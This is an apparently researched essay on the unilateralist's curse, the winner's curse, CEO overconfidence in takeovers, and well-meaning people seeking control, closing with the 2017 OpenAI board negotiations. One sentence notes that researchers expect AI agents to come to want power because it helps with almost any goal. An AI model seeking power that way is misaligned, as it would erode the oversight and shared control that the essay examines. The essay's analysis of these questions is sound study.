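Let *V* be the true value of the action. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*. If the action is harmful, each person wrongly thinks it is worthwhile with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). All *N* people hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

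For the sealant, *V* is −£1,000. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £1,000. An owner acts if her error is greater than +£1,000, which has a probability of about 16%. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that somebody pours the sealant is about 58%.

| People able to act | Chance that somebody acts | Average of the highest estimate |
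|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 50% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.87 |

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. If this were as harmful as the sealant, relative to the size of the countries' errors in judging its value, at least one of them would almost certainly do it.

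The curse alone does not give anyone lasting power. If errors are independent from one proposal to the next, Ruth may decide about the sealant and Tom about the boiler. But if Ruth's estimates were always £500 higher than the others', she would be ready to act on 31% of proposals as harmful as the sealant, compared with 16% for each of her neighbours.

The model assumes that everyone is well-meaning, so it shows that harmful actions don't require selfish motives, but it doesn't show that real unilateralists lack them. Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. But Austin was looking forward to "a spot of hunting", so he wasn't acting only for the common good. Their case of *The Progressive* fits the assumption better. In the late 1970s, the magazine's staff figured out how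 a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. However, Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good.

### Paying too much for a jar of coins

The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction pays more than the prize is worth. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill for oil in the same place. The oil is worth about the same to each of them, but nobody knows how much there is. The company with the highest estimate usually wins, and its estimate is probably too high. Unlike the owners on the roof, the bidders want the prize for themselves, and the winner bears the loss.

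Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) demonstrated this with 419 business students in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*. Each of 12 classes took part in four auctions, for 800 pennies, 160 nickels and two lots of paper clips with an assigned price. Each lot was worth $8.00, which the students didn't know. They wrote down a bid and an estimate of the lot's value, with a $2 prize for the closest estimate. They learned that they were bidding against a group of 4 to 26 people.

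The average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, and winners lost about $2 on average. Students underestimated the value on average, but the few who greatly overestimated it won. Students should have been more cautious in larger groups, because the highest of 26 estimates is likely to be further off than the highest of four. But the number of rivals had no significant effect on their bids, so the average winning bid rose by about 18 cents with each additional bidder.

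Results varied widely around the average loss. The researchers calculated each auction's winning bid by averaging the highest bids from all the groups they could have formed within the class, and a few very high bids had a large influence. In 22 of the 48 auctions, the average winning bid was below $8.00. Some winners may also have knowingly paid extra because they enjoyed winning.

Other studies have found the same mistake. The economist Gary Charness, writing about *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, says that even experienced bidders make it. *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game* (Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) found it in a substantial fraction of its auctions. But Thaler (1988) points out in *Anomalies* that the mistake can't occur if every bidder is rational, because rational bidders lower their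 bids to allow for it.

### What the error is

Suppose a new sealant is equally likely to be good or bad, and each owner's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If Ruth's impression is favourable, she should be 75% sure that the sealant is good, and over many such judgements she would be perfectly calibrated.

But Ruth's decision to pour the sealant matters only if the other four hold back, since otherwise somebody will pour it anyway. If everyone follows their own impression, the four hold back only if all their impressions are unfavourable. One of these cancels out Ruth's favourable impression, and each of the other three triples the odds that the sealant is bad, which brings them to 27 to 1. So when Ruth's decision matters, the chance that she is right is under 4%, not 75%.

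She errs by using a generally reliable estimate without asking what must be true if her choice decides the outcome. This differs from overconfidence because she can make the error without overestimating her ability, thinking herself better than her neighbours, or being more certain than her accuracy warrants. But if she knew that the other four had looked carefully and disagreed, and she still preferred her own impression, she would be overrating her judgement relative to theirs.

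Overconfidence can still make matters worse. If all five owners overrated the original sealant by £500 on average, the chance that somebody would pour it would rise from 58% to 84%. In auctions, people who are too certain of their information are more prone to the winner's curse, according to work by Biais and colleagues cited in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022).

Niederle and Vespa (2023) review experiments on this kind of reasoning in *Cognitive Limitations*. In one, a computer drew a ball from a jar of seven red balls and three blue ones. A participant and two computer voters then chose a colour by majority, and the participant won a prize if the majority chose correctly. One computer always voted red, and the other always voted for the ball's actual colour. The participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which happened only when the ball was blue. So participants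 should always have voted blue, but only about 15% did.

When told that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54% of people voted blue. In a similar experiment, about three-quarters chose correctly after seeing the computers disagree, so most could draw the right conclusion once they were in the situation. But only 20% chose correctly when they again had to vote without seeing the computers' votes. The third test is whether feedback corrects the error, and most people learned very little from practice, even though they could see the answer.

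### Allowing for other people's restraint

If everyone in a group understands the problem, each person can wait for a higher estimate of an action's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the thresholds for actions that are as likely to be good as bad, and whose values vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1.

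For four people and an action worth −1, this reduces the chance that at least one of them acts from 50% to 9%. It also makes them slightly less likely to do something useful, since the chance would fall from almost 100% to 94% if the action were worth +1.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why people can't simply hold back whenever they imagine that everyone else has done so. If Ruth always stays at home because her neighbours' silence suggests that the sealant is bad, they can reason the same way and stay at home too. But then their silence is no evidence about the sealant, and Ruth has a reason to trust her own impression again.

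The post's solution is for people with a favourable impression of an action to carry it out only some of the time. In a group of fifteen people who are each right 75% of the time, those with a favourable impression should act about 15% of the time. By the post's formula, this lowers the chance that somebody carries out a bad action from 99%, when everyone acts on their own impression, to about 43%. But it raises the chance that nobody carries out a good one from almost nothing to about 18%. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case.

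### Talking, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the curse. They can do this by sharing what they know, adjusting their own estimates, or letting the group decide even if they disagree. The table shows how different rules would work for five owners, with the same errors as before.

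| Rule | Chance that an action worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an action worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone may block | Almost 0% | 42% |

Discussion could match the fourth row if everyone honestly reported their estimates and gave all of them equal weight. But people may not know who else could act, and sharing the details may be dangerous if the question is whether to publish a weapon design. People may also still disagree after a long discussion.

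Naming one person to decide removes the curse, even if that person is chosen arbitrarily. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of always letting the tallest member decide. But this rule gives one person all the power and does nothing to correct her mistakes. Voting works better, although the group has to decide who votes. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action too much, because people who disliked the idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Millions of people who would suffer the consequences may also have no vote.

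Scientists have sometimes managed to agree on restraint. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

The last row of the table shows the reverse problem, in which any one person can block an action. Influence then goes to whoever underrates the action most, and five well-meaning people would stop a good action 58% of the time. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has such a veto, though they may use it for national advantage as well as out of honest disagreement.

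A juror can also block a conviction if the verdict has to be unanimous. If each of twelve jurors independently recognised a guilty defendant 75% of the time and voted accordingly, all twelve would vote to convict only about 3% of the time. But a juror's vote affects the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict, and a juror who realises this may vote to convict despite her doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that when jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more likely. Many people do seem to reason this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence.

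### When the lone dissenter is right

Some people whose actions many now admire would not have acted if they had followed the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who succeeded and forget those who did harm. They also suggest that an imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak.

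A better answer, from a reader's reply to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. The argument for conformity treats other people's restraint as evidence that an action is harmful, but it is much weaker evidence if they hold back to protect themselves. Agreement is also less informative when everyone relies on the same source. If five owners have read the same misleading leaflet about sealants, their vote will repeat its mistake.

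Hornbein (2020) thinks that the benefits of acting alone usually far outweigh the harms. He gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. He argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the risk of losing funding or going to prison, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done more good than harm in the past, if other pressures made people too reluctant to act alone. Whether Ruth should be more cautious therefore depends partly on how reluctant her neighbours already are to act alone.

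The harm from acting alone also depends on what happens afterwards. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong argues that many institutions already limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are meant to detect the dangers. Entrepreneurs who ignore the majority mostly fail, but society benefits from the few who succeed. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with new, still unregulated technologies and very rare but disastrous accidents. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, because the usual safety reviews were not designed for the small chance that a virus escapes.

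## Chief executives and company takeovers

A chief executive who overestimates what another company is worth can buy it with her shareholders' money. The purchase gives her more staff, assets and decisions to make, even if it was a mistake. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) cites an estimate that buyers' shareholders lost more than $220 billion when takeover bids were announced between 1980 and 2001. Economists disagree about whether executives who make such purchases know that shareholders will lose or sincerely expect them to gain.

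### Empire-building and hubris

The economist Michael Jensen used the term "free cash flow" for the cash left over once a company has paid for all its worthwhile projects. *The Value of Corporate Takeovers* (1991) reports his claim that managers often spend this cash on unprofitable ventures instead of paying it out to shareholders. A larger company can bring its chief executive higher pay, more prestige and a safer job. On this empire-building account, a form of the self-interest account, she knows a takeover is bad for shareholders and goes ahead anyway.

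*The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (Roll, 1986) proposed instead that managers sincerely overvalue the companies they buy. For example, a company might be worth £100 million on the stock market, with no buyer able to make it worth more. Five potential buyers value it at £80 million, £90 million, £100 million, £110 million and £120 million. The two with the lowest estimates don't bid, because the shareholders could get more by selling on the stock market. The one with the highest estimate buys it for £115 million, so its own shareholders lose £15 million.

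As in the winner's curse, the highest estimate determines who buys, but in a takeover the buyer can overpay even without a rival bidder. A manager who understood this problem would suspect that her estimate was wrong if it was far above the market price, whereas one with hubris trusts it more than the combined judgement of everyone who trades the shares, which is a form of overplacement.

In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen objected that the figures did not fit Roll's claim that sellers gain at the buyers' expense. If Roll was right, buyers should lose about as much as sellers gain. But before 1980, buyers' shareholders broke even on average in mergers, which are usually friendly, and gained about 4% in tender offers, which are more often hostile. The two companies together had historically gained about 8% of their combined value.

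These averages suggest that takeovers create some value, but they are also consistent with some managers overpaying. If a target is worth £100 million alone and £110 million to the buyer, a manager who pays £115 million loses £5 million for her shareholders even though the takeover creates £10 million of value. Averages also can't distinguish hubris from empire-building, since both lead to too many takeovers, especially in companies with plenty of cash. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the executives believed.

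### What executives do with their own money

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred those beliefs from how chief executives handled their stock options. An executive's option is the right to buy shares in her company at a fixed price, usually the share price on the day she received the option. Most options last ten years, and she can use all of them after about four. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares rise to $35, an executive with 100,000 options can buy the shares, sell them at once and make $2.5 million. If she waits and the price falls back to $10, she makes nothing.

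A chief executive takes a risk by waiting to use her stock options, because her salary, reputation and other shares already depend on the same company. She can't sell the options, and the rules forbid her to offset the risk by betting against the company. An executive who dislikes risk should therefore use her options early, once the share price has risen enough. If she keeps holding them, she may expect the price to go on rising under her leadership.

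Malmendier and Tate called chief executives "Longholders" if they had ever kept an option until its final year, even though the shares were by then worth at least 40% more than the option's fixed purchase price. They based this threshold on a model of a cautious executive with about two-thirds of her wealth in the company. The exact threshold hardly matters, because in the median case the shares were worth about three and a half times the fixed price.

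Malmendier and Tate first used this approach in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004), a study of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Besides Longholders, they looked at executives who repeatedly kept valuable options past the fifth year, and at those who habitually bought extra shares in their own company. They expected overconfident executives to spend more freely when their companies had cash. An executive who overestimates returns by 25% thinks a project returning 80 cents on the dollar breaks even. But she also thinks investors undervalue her company, so if she had to sell new shares to pay for the project, the price would seem too low to her.

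Their results fitted this prediction. When a company's cash flow rose by a dollar, executives who repeatedly kept their options past the fifth year increased investment by about 23 cents more than other executives. Among Longholders, the effect was statistically significant only in the 20% of companies that depended most on selling new shares. The managers Jensen described would also spend spare cash, but they would have no reason to keep so much of their own money in companies they knew they were mismanaging.

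### Takeovers and the reaction of investors

The takeover study covered 394 of these companies and 738 chief executives, of whom 80 were Longholders. Longholders made at least one takeover in 108 of 662 company-years, or 16.3%. Other chief executives did so in 343 of 3,249, or 10.6%. The odds of a takeover (the chance that one happens divided by the chance that none does) were 65% higher for Longholders.

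Companies that attract such executives might have more reason to buy other companies. Malmendier and Tate therefore compared chief executives of the same company, and adjusted for changes in its size, cash flow and investment opportunities. The odds of a takeover were then about 2.2 times as high for Longholders. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never kept an option to the end and made no takeovers in the four years studied. His successor, Reuben Mark, kept some to the end and made four takeovers in eleven years.

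To judge whether these were good purchases, the researchers compared the change in the buyer's share price with the change in the American stock market over the three days around each announcement.

| | Longholders | Other chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years with a takeover | 16.3% | 10.6% |
| Share price reaction, all bids | −0.90% | −0.12% |
| Bids paid for with cash or debt | −0.32% | +0.70% |
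| Bids paid for at least partly with shares | −1.35% | −0.75% |

For a buyer worth $5 billion, the average reaction would be a loss of $45 million under a Longholder and $6 million under another chief executive. The gap grew slightly when the researchers controlled for the method of payment, whether the companies were in the same industry, and the executive's holdings. Longholders made just under a quarter of the bids in the sample, but these accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that buyers' shareholders lost.

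These reactions show what investors thought of the bids, not how the takeovers turned out. Longholders were especially likely to buy when they had plenty of cash and to buy companies in other industries, a type of takeover that several earlier studies found to destroy value. Both patterns fit the overconfidence theory, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

### Do the executives pay for their error?

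An executive's handling of her stock options puts her own money at risk. An empire-builder who knows that her takeovers harm the company should keep as little of her wealth in it as possible and exercise her options at the first good opportunity. Longholders instead keep their wealth tied to the company by holding their options past good opportunities to exercise them.

Longholders took a large risk with their own wealth by holding on to their options. On average they earned nothing extra for it, though they did not reliably lose money either. Malmendier and Tate calculated what Longholders would have earned if they had used each option a year earlier and invested the money in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. They would have earned about 3% more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the median case they would have earned about 3% less, but in one case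 in ten they would have earned at least 39% more.

The evidence on the first test counts against pure self-interest. These executives may not have been worse off overall, because the pay and prestige of running a larger company may have been worth more to them than the risk on their options. But that would explain only the takeovers, since a selfish executive could have made the same takeovers and also protected her own money.

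The evidence against rationalisation is much weaker, since a chief executive's wish to run a larger company may also distort how she judges her own investments. Malmendier and Tate cite research showing that people are especially overconfident about outcomes to which they are highly committed. They also observe that managerial skill is hard to judge even afterwards, because many other things affect a company's results. Both an honest mistake and a flattering belief would easily persist in these conditions. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to apply the second test and vary how much an executive stands to gain from a takeover.

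Shares and options already reward chief executives for correctly judging what will make their company more valuable, but these rewards don't seem to prevent overconfident mistakes. Malmendier and Tate argue that they are unlikely to stop an overconfident chief executive, because she already thinks she is doing what is best for shareholders. They suggest limiting the cash she can spend and relying on independent directors to question her projects.

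### Other reasons to hold options

Longholders don't seem to have kept their options because of good inside information, since on average they didn't profit from waiting. Malmendier and Tate also separated the Longholders who had usually gained by waiting from those who had usually lost. Compared with executives who were not Longholders, the odds of a takeover were 3.4 times as high for those who had usually lost and 1.4 times as high for those who had usually gained. The difference between the two groups could be chance, but the result for those who had usually lost is hard to attribute to superior knowledge. Executives who had left valuable options unused once also tended to do so again, whereas someone acting on inside information should sometimes have good news and sometimes bad.

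Another possibility is signalling, which means doing something costly to convince others of a fact they can't observe. An executive might hold her options to show investors that she has confidence in a planned takeover. Investors should then welcome the takeover, but they reacted worse to Longholders' bids than to other bids. Malmendier and Tate concede that investors might have reacted even worse if the executives had used their options. However, Longholders also seemed to make more takeovers than others after their options had expired, when holding them could no longer be a signal.

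Longholders might mind risk less than other people, which would explain why they kept their options and perhaps why they liked takeovers. But an executive who doesn't mind risk still has no reason to pay more for a company than it is worth. She would have to enjoy risk for its own sake, and then it would be odd for her to favour purchases in other industries, which usually spread a company's risks. Malmendier and Tate add that Longholders preferred to pay in cash, but this evidence is weaker because the preference was clear only when their company had a low stock market valuation for its industry.

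More than two-thirds of Longholders had made other transactions in their personal portfolios during the two years before the final year of the options they kept, so inertia does not explain the pattern either.

The researchers also used a measure of confidence that was not based on options. They counted how often leading business newspapers and magazines described each chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic", and how often as "cautious", "conservative" or something similar. They used only articles from before an executive's first takeover, so that takeovers would not influence the descriptions. The odds of a first takeover were about 1.8 times as high for executives whom the press had mostly called confident, and 2.5 times as high after the researchers adjusted for age, education and job titles. But the correlation between being a Longholder and being called confident by the press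 was only 0.10, so the two measures often identified different people.

### Overconfidence or low ability?

Malmendier and Tate argue in a footnote that someone who invests too much in her own company and makes bad takeovers is better described as overconfident than as "low-skilled", because her mistakes all suggest that she overestimates future returns.

Later research makes this alternative harder to dismiss. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, in *What is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities and abilities. Longholders had many traits traditionally associated with overconfidence, but also scored lower on general ability. Company investment depended more on cash flow both under Longholders and under less able chief executives.

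Low ability and overconfidence may be hard to separate. If two executives both expect 60% of their projects to succeed, and one succeeds with 60% and the other with 50%, the less able executive is also overconfident. But a less able executive who doesn't think especially highly of herself might also hold on to her stock options because she doesn't understand the risk, and overpay for companies because she is bad at valuing them. The takeover results may therefore overstate how much harm comes from confidence alone.

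Malmendier and Tate (2015) reviewed the large literature based on their measure and added evidence that overconfidence affects investment. This time they accounted for the possibility that a chief executive's earlier decisions may have caused the company's difficulty in raising money.

### How overconfident managers reach the top

Competition for promotion may help explain why overconfident people run large companies. Li's *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* summarises a 2008 model by the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, in which managers compete to replace a retiring chief executive. An overconfident manager underestimates risk, takes more of it without meaning to, and is therefore more likely to produce the highest profit and get the job.

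Suppose ten equally skilled managers are competing for a promotion. Seven judge risk accurately and choose a safe project, which earns either £8 million or £12 million with equal probability. Three are overconfident and choose a risky project, which earns either nothing or £20 million with equal probability. Both projects earn £10 million on average. The board promotes whoever earns the most and chooses at random if there is a tie. At least one of the three risky projects succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8, so an overconfident manager gets the job 87.5% of the time, although only 30% of the candidates are overconfident.

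The result would be the same if a successful risky project earned only £18 million, so that risky projects earned less than the safe one on average. A similar process can put overconfident traders among the richest few. But in the promotion contest, a lucky winner gains authority over everyone else's projects. She may also become more confident, because people tend to credit success to their own actions and blame failure on bad luck.

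The board can reasonably promote her, because if managers differ in skill and the board can't observe it directly, a high profit is some evidence of skill. Goel and Thakor also argue that moderate overconfidence can benefit a company by offsetting a chief executive's excessive caution, but that too much overconfidence does harm.

*Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea with an option-based measure and found that overconfident senior executives were more likely to become chief executive. Mature, low-risk companies that might need a new strategy tended to appoint them. These companies became more valuable and innovated more efficiently as a result. Li found that overconfident chief executives were disproportionately common in innovative industries. This fits the contest model if results vary more in those industries, but overconfident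 people may also choose to work there.

A manager who judges risk accurately but badly wants promotion might take the same risks. In the example, a manager with a safe project gets the job only if all three risky projects fail, and then has a one-in-seven chance, or less than 2% overall. Switching to the risky project would raise his chance to about 23%. We couldn't tell from his promotion alone whether he had misjudged the risk or accepted it to get the job. His stock options are better evidence, because a manager who knew he was gambling would have reason to exercise them early. But an executive who expects promotion might also hold his options because he thinks, perhaps correctly, that the company will do better once he runs it.

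## Seeking control for the common good

A manager who seeks the top job because he thinks his company would do better under him also gets a higher salary if he wins it. Revolutionaries, campaigners and founders of charities often say they want power only to do good, and some probably mean it. Several writers have tried to explain how sincere concern for others can lead someone to seek control over them.

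### The honest revolutionary

Yudkowsky proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2008. He assumed that ancestral leaders who used their power for themselves, for example by giving their own children more of the meat, left more descendants. But nobody would have followed a man who openly asked for power for that reason, and a man who lied about his reasons might have given himself away. Evolution would have favoured people who honestly believed that the present leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed to replace them, and who discovered only afterwards that they enjoyed being in charge.

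The young revolutionary in this story has no secret plan, even an unconscious one. He doesn't know how he will react to power because he has never had any. Once he has it, he wants to keep it, and it seems right to him that his own children should get more help than others.

Natural selection explains why such people are common. The misplaced-confidence account fits the revolutionary before he takes power, because he wrongly expects to rule more honestly than his predecessors. The rationalisation account fits him afterwards, when he likes what he has and finds reasons why he deserves it. The candidates in Munich became more confident when they had an employer to persuade, but the revolutionary needs no such motive at the time, because he inherited the belief from his ancestors.

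His mistake is to compare his own intentions with other people's conduct. Suppose ten sincere reformers took power in neighbouring tribes and seven became corrupt. He may feel certain that he would be like the other three because he knows he is sincere. But the seven were sincere too, so his sincerity isn't evidence either way. Unless he knows of something else that sets him apart, he should put his own chance of becoming corrupt at about 70%.

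Yudkowsky had little evidence for his theory and accepted that some readers would call it a just-so story. He described how a journalist once wrote an unfair article about him. While writing his own version, he realised that nobody would stop him from telling only his side, and the thought gave him a rush of pleasure. He acknowledged that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have kept anyone from rising far above the rest, in which case there was often no chief to overthrow.

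Readers suggested other explanations. One pointed out that power helps with almost any goal, so an intelligent being could come to want it without having evolved to like it. Some researchers expect the same of AI agents. Another reader doubted that revolutionaries change much. Stalin might have agreed before he had any power that preserving communism was worth sending many opponents to labour camps. If so, his ideals were mistaken, and he did not betray them when he gained power.

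### Should a good person want power?

One commenter asked Yudkowsky why he wouldn't want to be king, arguing that someone with good aims can achieve more of them with power, so turning it down looks like a selfish wish to avoid trouble. Another added that if power corrupts everybody, a good person would rule no worse than anyone else, and probably a little better because they would know the danger.

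Whether this is right depends on what would happen if the good person refused. Suppose sole control of Ruth's building is worth 100 to the owners if the person in charge stays honest and −100 if she becomes corrupt, while shared control is worth 40. If *c* is the chance that power corrupts her, sole control is worth 100(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 100 − 200*c* on average. That is 20 for Ruth, whose *c* is 0.4, and 0 for Tom, whose *c* is 0.5.

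If one of them has to have sole control, the commenters are right and Ruth should take it. But if the owners can share control, she should refuse, because shared control is worth 40 and her rule only 20. Sole control would be better only if *c* were below 0.3. If Ruth overestimates her resistance to power and thinks her own *c* is 0.2, she will value her rule at 60 and take over, even if she has no wish for power. This would leave the building worse off by 20.

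The second commenter made a similar point about George Washington, who according to a popular story refused to become king of the United States. His refusal did not lead to a worse king, because nobody became king. A comparison between taking power and refusing it should also include the ruler's successors. Another reader gave the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, an able ruler who left the empire to his disastrous son Commodus.

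Yudkowsky accepted that a good person might someday have no ethical choice except to take power, but he thought that anyone who believed this of himself should be very sceptical of that belief. He recommended looking for ways to avoid seizing power, and he admired the designers of a working constitution more than the wisest king.

### From responsibility to control

People may also seek control out of a sense of duty. In *Against responsibility* (2017), Hoffman argued that people try to control whatever they feel responsible for, so someone who feels responsible for everything will try to control everything. He was criticising a way of thinking he saw among effective altruists, who try to use money and time where they will do the most good.

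Hoffman starts from the idea that if you could have saved a life with what you spent on coffee, your money isn't really yours to spend as you like. But other people also spend their money badly, and if you are responsible for everything that happens, you are responsible for that too. Suppose Alice gives to a charity for rare diseases in cute puppies, while Bob gives to one that prevents malaria. If you could send extra money to one of them, you would choose Bob. Hoffman sees no reason, on this way of thinking, why the answer should change if you are Bob. By the same reasoning, you should then try to get Alice's money, and her right to decide for herself looks like an obstacle.

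This is the misplaced-confidence account, with control sought as a means to another goal. Bob wants fewer people to die of malaria, and he takes over because he thinks he will spend the money better. The argument works only if he is right, and Alice may have reasoned the same way and concluded that she would spend it better. Hoffman objects that people with any goal could plan to gain control first and do good with it later. They would get in each other's way, and most would never get past the first step.

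He also says that such people gather resources before they have a specific use for them. His example is GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. At the time, its impact page reported how much money it had directed and how many people had visited its website, but not how much good its donors would have done otherwise. In a footnote, he concedes that GiveWell did examine this in another report. About a quarter of the donations it influenced would have gone to other charities working in poor countries, and another quarter to charities working in rich ones. Hoffman says he chose GiveWell because it was unusually open, not unusually bad.

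Some of the people Hoffman describes gain followers without having to push anyone aside. He thinks the same sense of responsibility makes others so anxious about every choice that they want someone to tell them what to do and how much is enough. Whoever is willing to tell them gains influence. Selection would then favour people who are sure of their answers, whether or not they are good.

Hoffman based all this on what he had seen around him, and said he was far from certain that it was right. One reader defended GiveWell, saying he was willing to give money but not much time. He followed its recommendations because it had done far more research than he could and was open about its past mistakes. This is ordinary deference to someone with better judgement, since the donor compares GiveWell's judgement with his own and can stop listening whenever he likes. In Hoffman's example, Bob makes that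 comparison for Alice.

Another reader blamed the calculation, not the concern for all consequences. Rule consequentialists, who judge actions by whether everyone would benefit if people generally followed a certain rule, already have a reason not to take Alice's money. So does anyone who counts the lost trust and the chance of being wrong among the consequences.

The same behaviour can also have a selfish source. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Against responsibility* knew someone who had reasoned his way from utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being, to doing what suited himself. Another commenter replied that this sounded like motivated reasoning. A person who wants control could likewise find the reasoning Hoffman describes convincing because it justifies seeking control.

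### Seeking power without being power-hungry

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called a group "structurally power-seeking", whatever its motives, if it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He applied the term to people who work on making AI safe. They raise large sums of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire people who share their concerns, and try to keep some research secret. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, did not think this made them selfish or even mistaken.

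Ngo's definition fits all four accounts because it concerns only what a group does. But the reasons he gives for the behaviour are close to the misplaced-confidence account. He says AI safety advocates think in terms of results, feel that time is short, and often believe that the rest of the world won't act until it is too late. Whether their confidence is misplaced depends on whether that last belief is true. Ngo expected more people to take the risks seriously as AI improved. If he was right, someone who takes permanent control because others judge badly today may be keeping it from people who will judge well in a few years.

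He also warned that people who think it is their job to ensure a good outcome will try to control anyone who might spoil it. The people they try to control resist, which makes the outcome look less certain, so the would-be controllers worry more and seek even more control.

Outsiders can't easily check people's motives, and people who seek power often invent good reasons for it afterward. Ngo therefore thought it sensible for outsiders to judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it.

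As Ngo accepted, everyone who wants to achieve anything has to seek some power, so calling a group power-seeking means little without a comparison. He claimed that the AI safety community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups do, but he did not measure this. One commenter suggested that people who ignore the risks of AI probably lack some important kind of competence. Ngo replied that people who take those risks seriously usually lack another kind, because those who are good with abstract ideas are often worse at handling complicated, fast-moving events. If so, an advocate whose judgement about the danger is sound might still be wrong to trust it about politics.

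Others disputed his advice. One thought advocates should also try to get better at winning power struggles. A later reviewer argued that AI safety would divide American voters along party lines once it became prominent, no matter how cooperative its advocates were.

### Why high stakes don't settle who should decide

Everyone in these arguments starts from the belief that something matters enormously, whether it is the tribe, the poor or the future of humanity. But how much it matters doesn't determine who should be in charge of it. When Ruth compares her chance of being right about a repair with Tom's, the value of a correct decision multiplies both chances equally. If that value were a thousand times larger, the same person should still decide, although choosing the wrong person would do a thousand times as much damage.

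To conclude that she should control something because it matters, Ruth has to know how well she would decide compared with everyone else who might. She can easily overlook this comparison, because people who think hard about a problem tend to notice how little others are doing about it. She also has to compare herself with the right alternative, since she may decide better than each of her neighbours but worse than all of them voting together. Acting on her own opinion also exposes the building to the unilateralist's curse. Finally, she has to predict how she will behave once nobody can remove her.

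### The 2017 negotiations over OpenAI

The founders of OpenAI argued about these points in 2017. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. In an April 2016 email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that they had founded OpenAI because the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

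By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computers. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails in response to a lawsuit by Musk. By its account, Musk and the other founders agreed in the summer of 2017 to create a company that could take money from investors, but he wanted most of the shares, full control and the post of chief executive.

In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that Brockman, Sutskever and Altman hold three more seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people, and with sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had invited to join was against them, "we should probably lose".

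Musk's majority under the proposal could look either temporary or permanent, depending on how far one trusted him. He would have appointed four of the seven directors, and all but one of the existing directors would have had to agree to each new one. His appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven for as long as they liked. Any two other directors could also have blocked its expansion, but only Musk would have had a majority while the board stayed small.

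Sutskever and Brockman raised this concern with Musk on 20 September, writing that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI better than humans. He had told them that he did not want to control AGI, but they worried that he would keep control when the time came "despite current intent to the contrary". Yudkowsky has the same worry about the young revolutionary. They pointed out that Musk feared a dictatorship by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, and said it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

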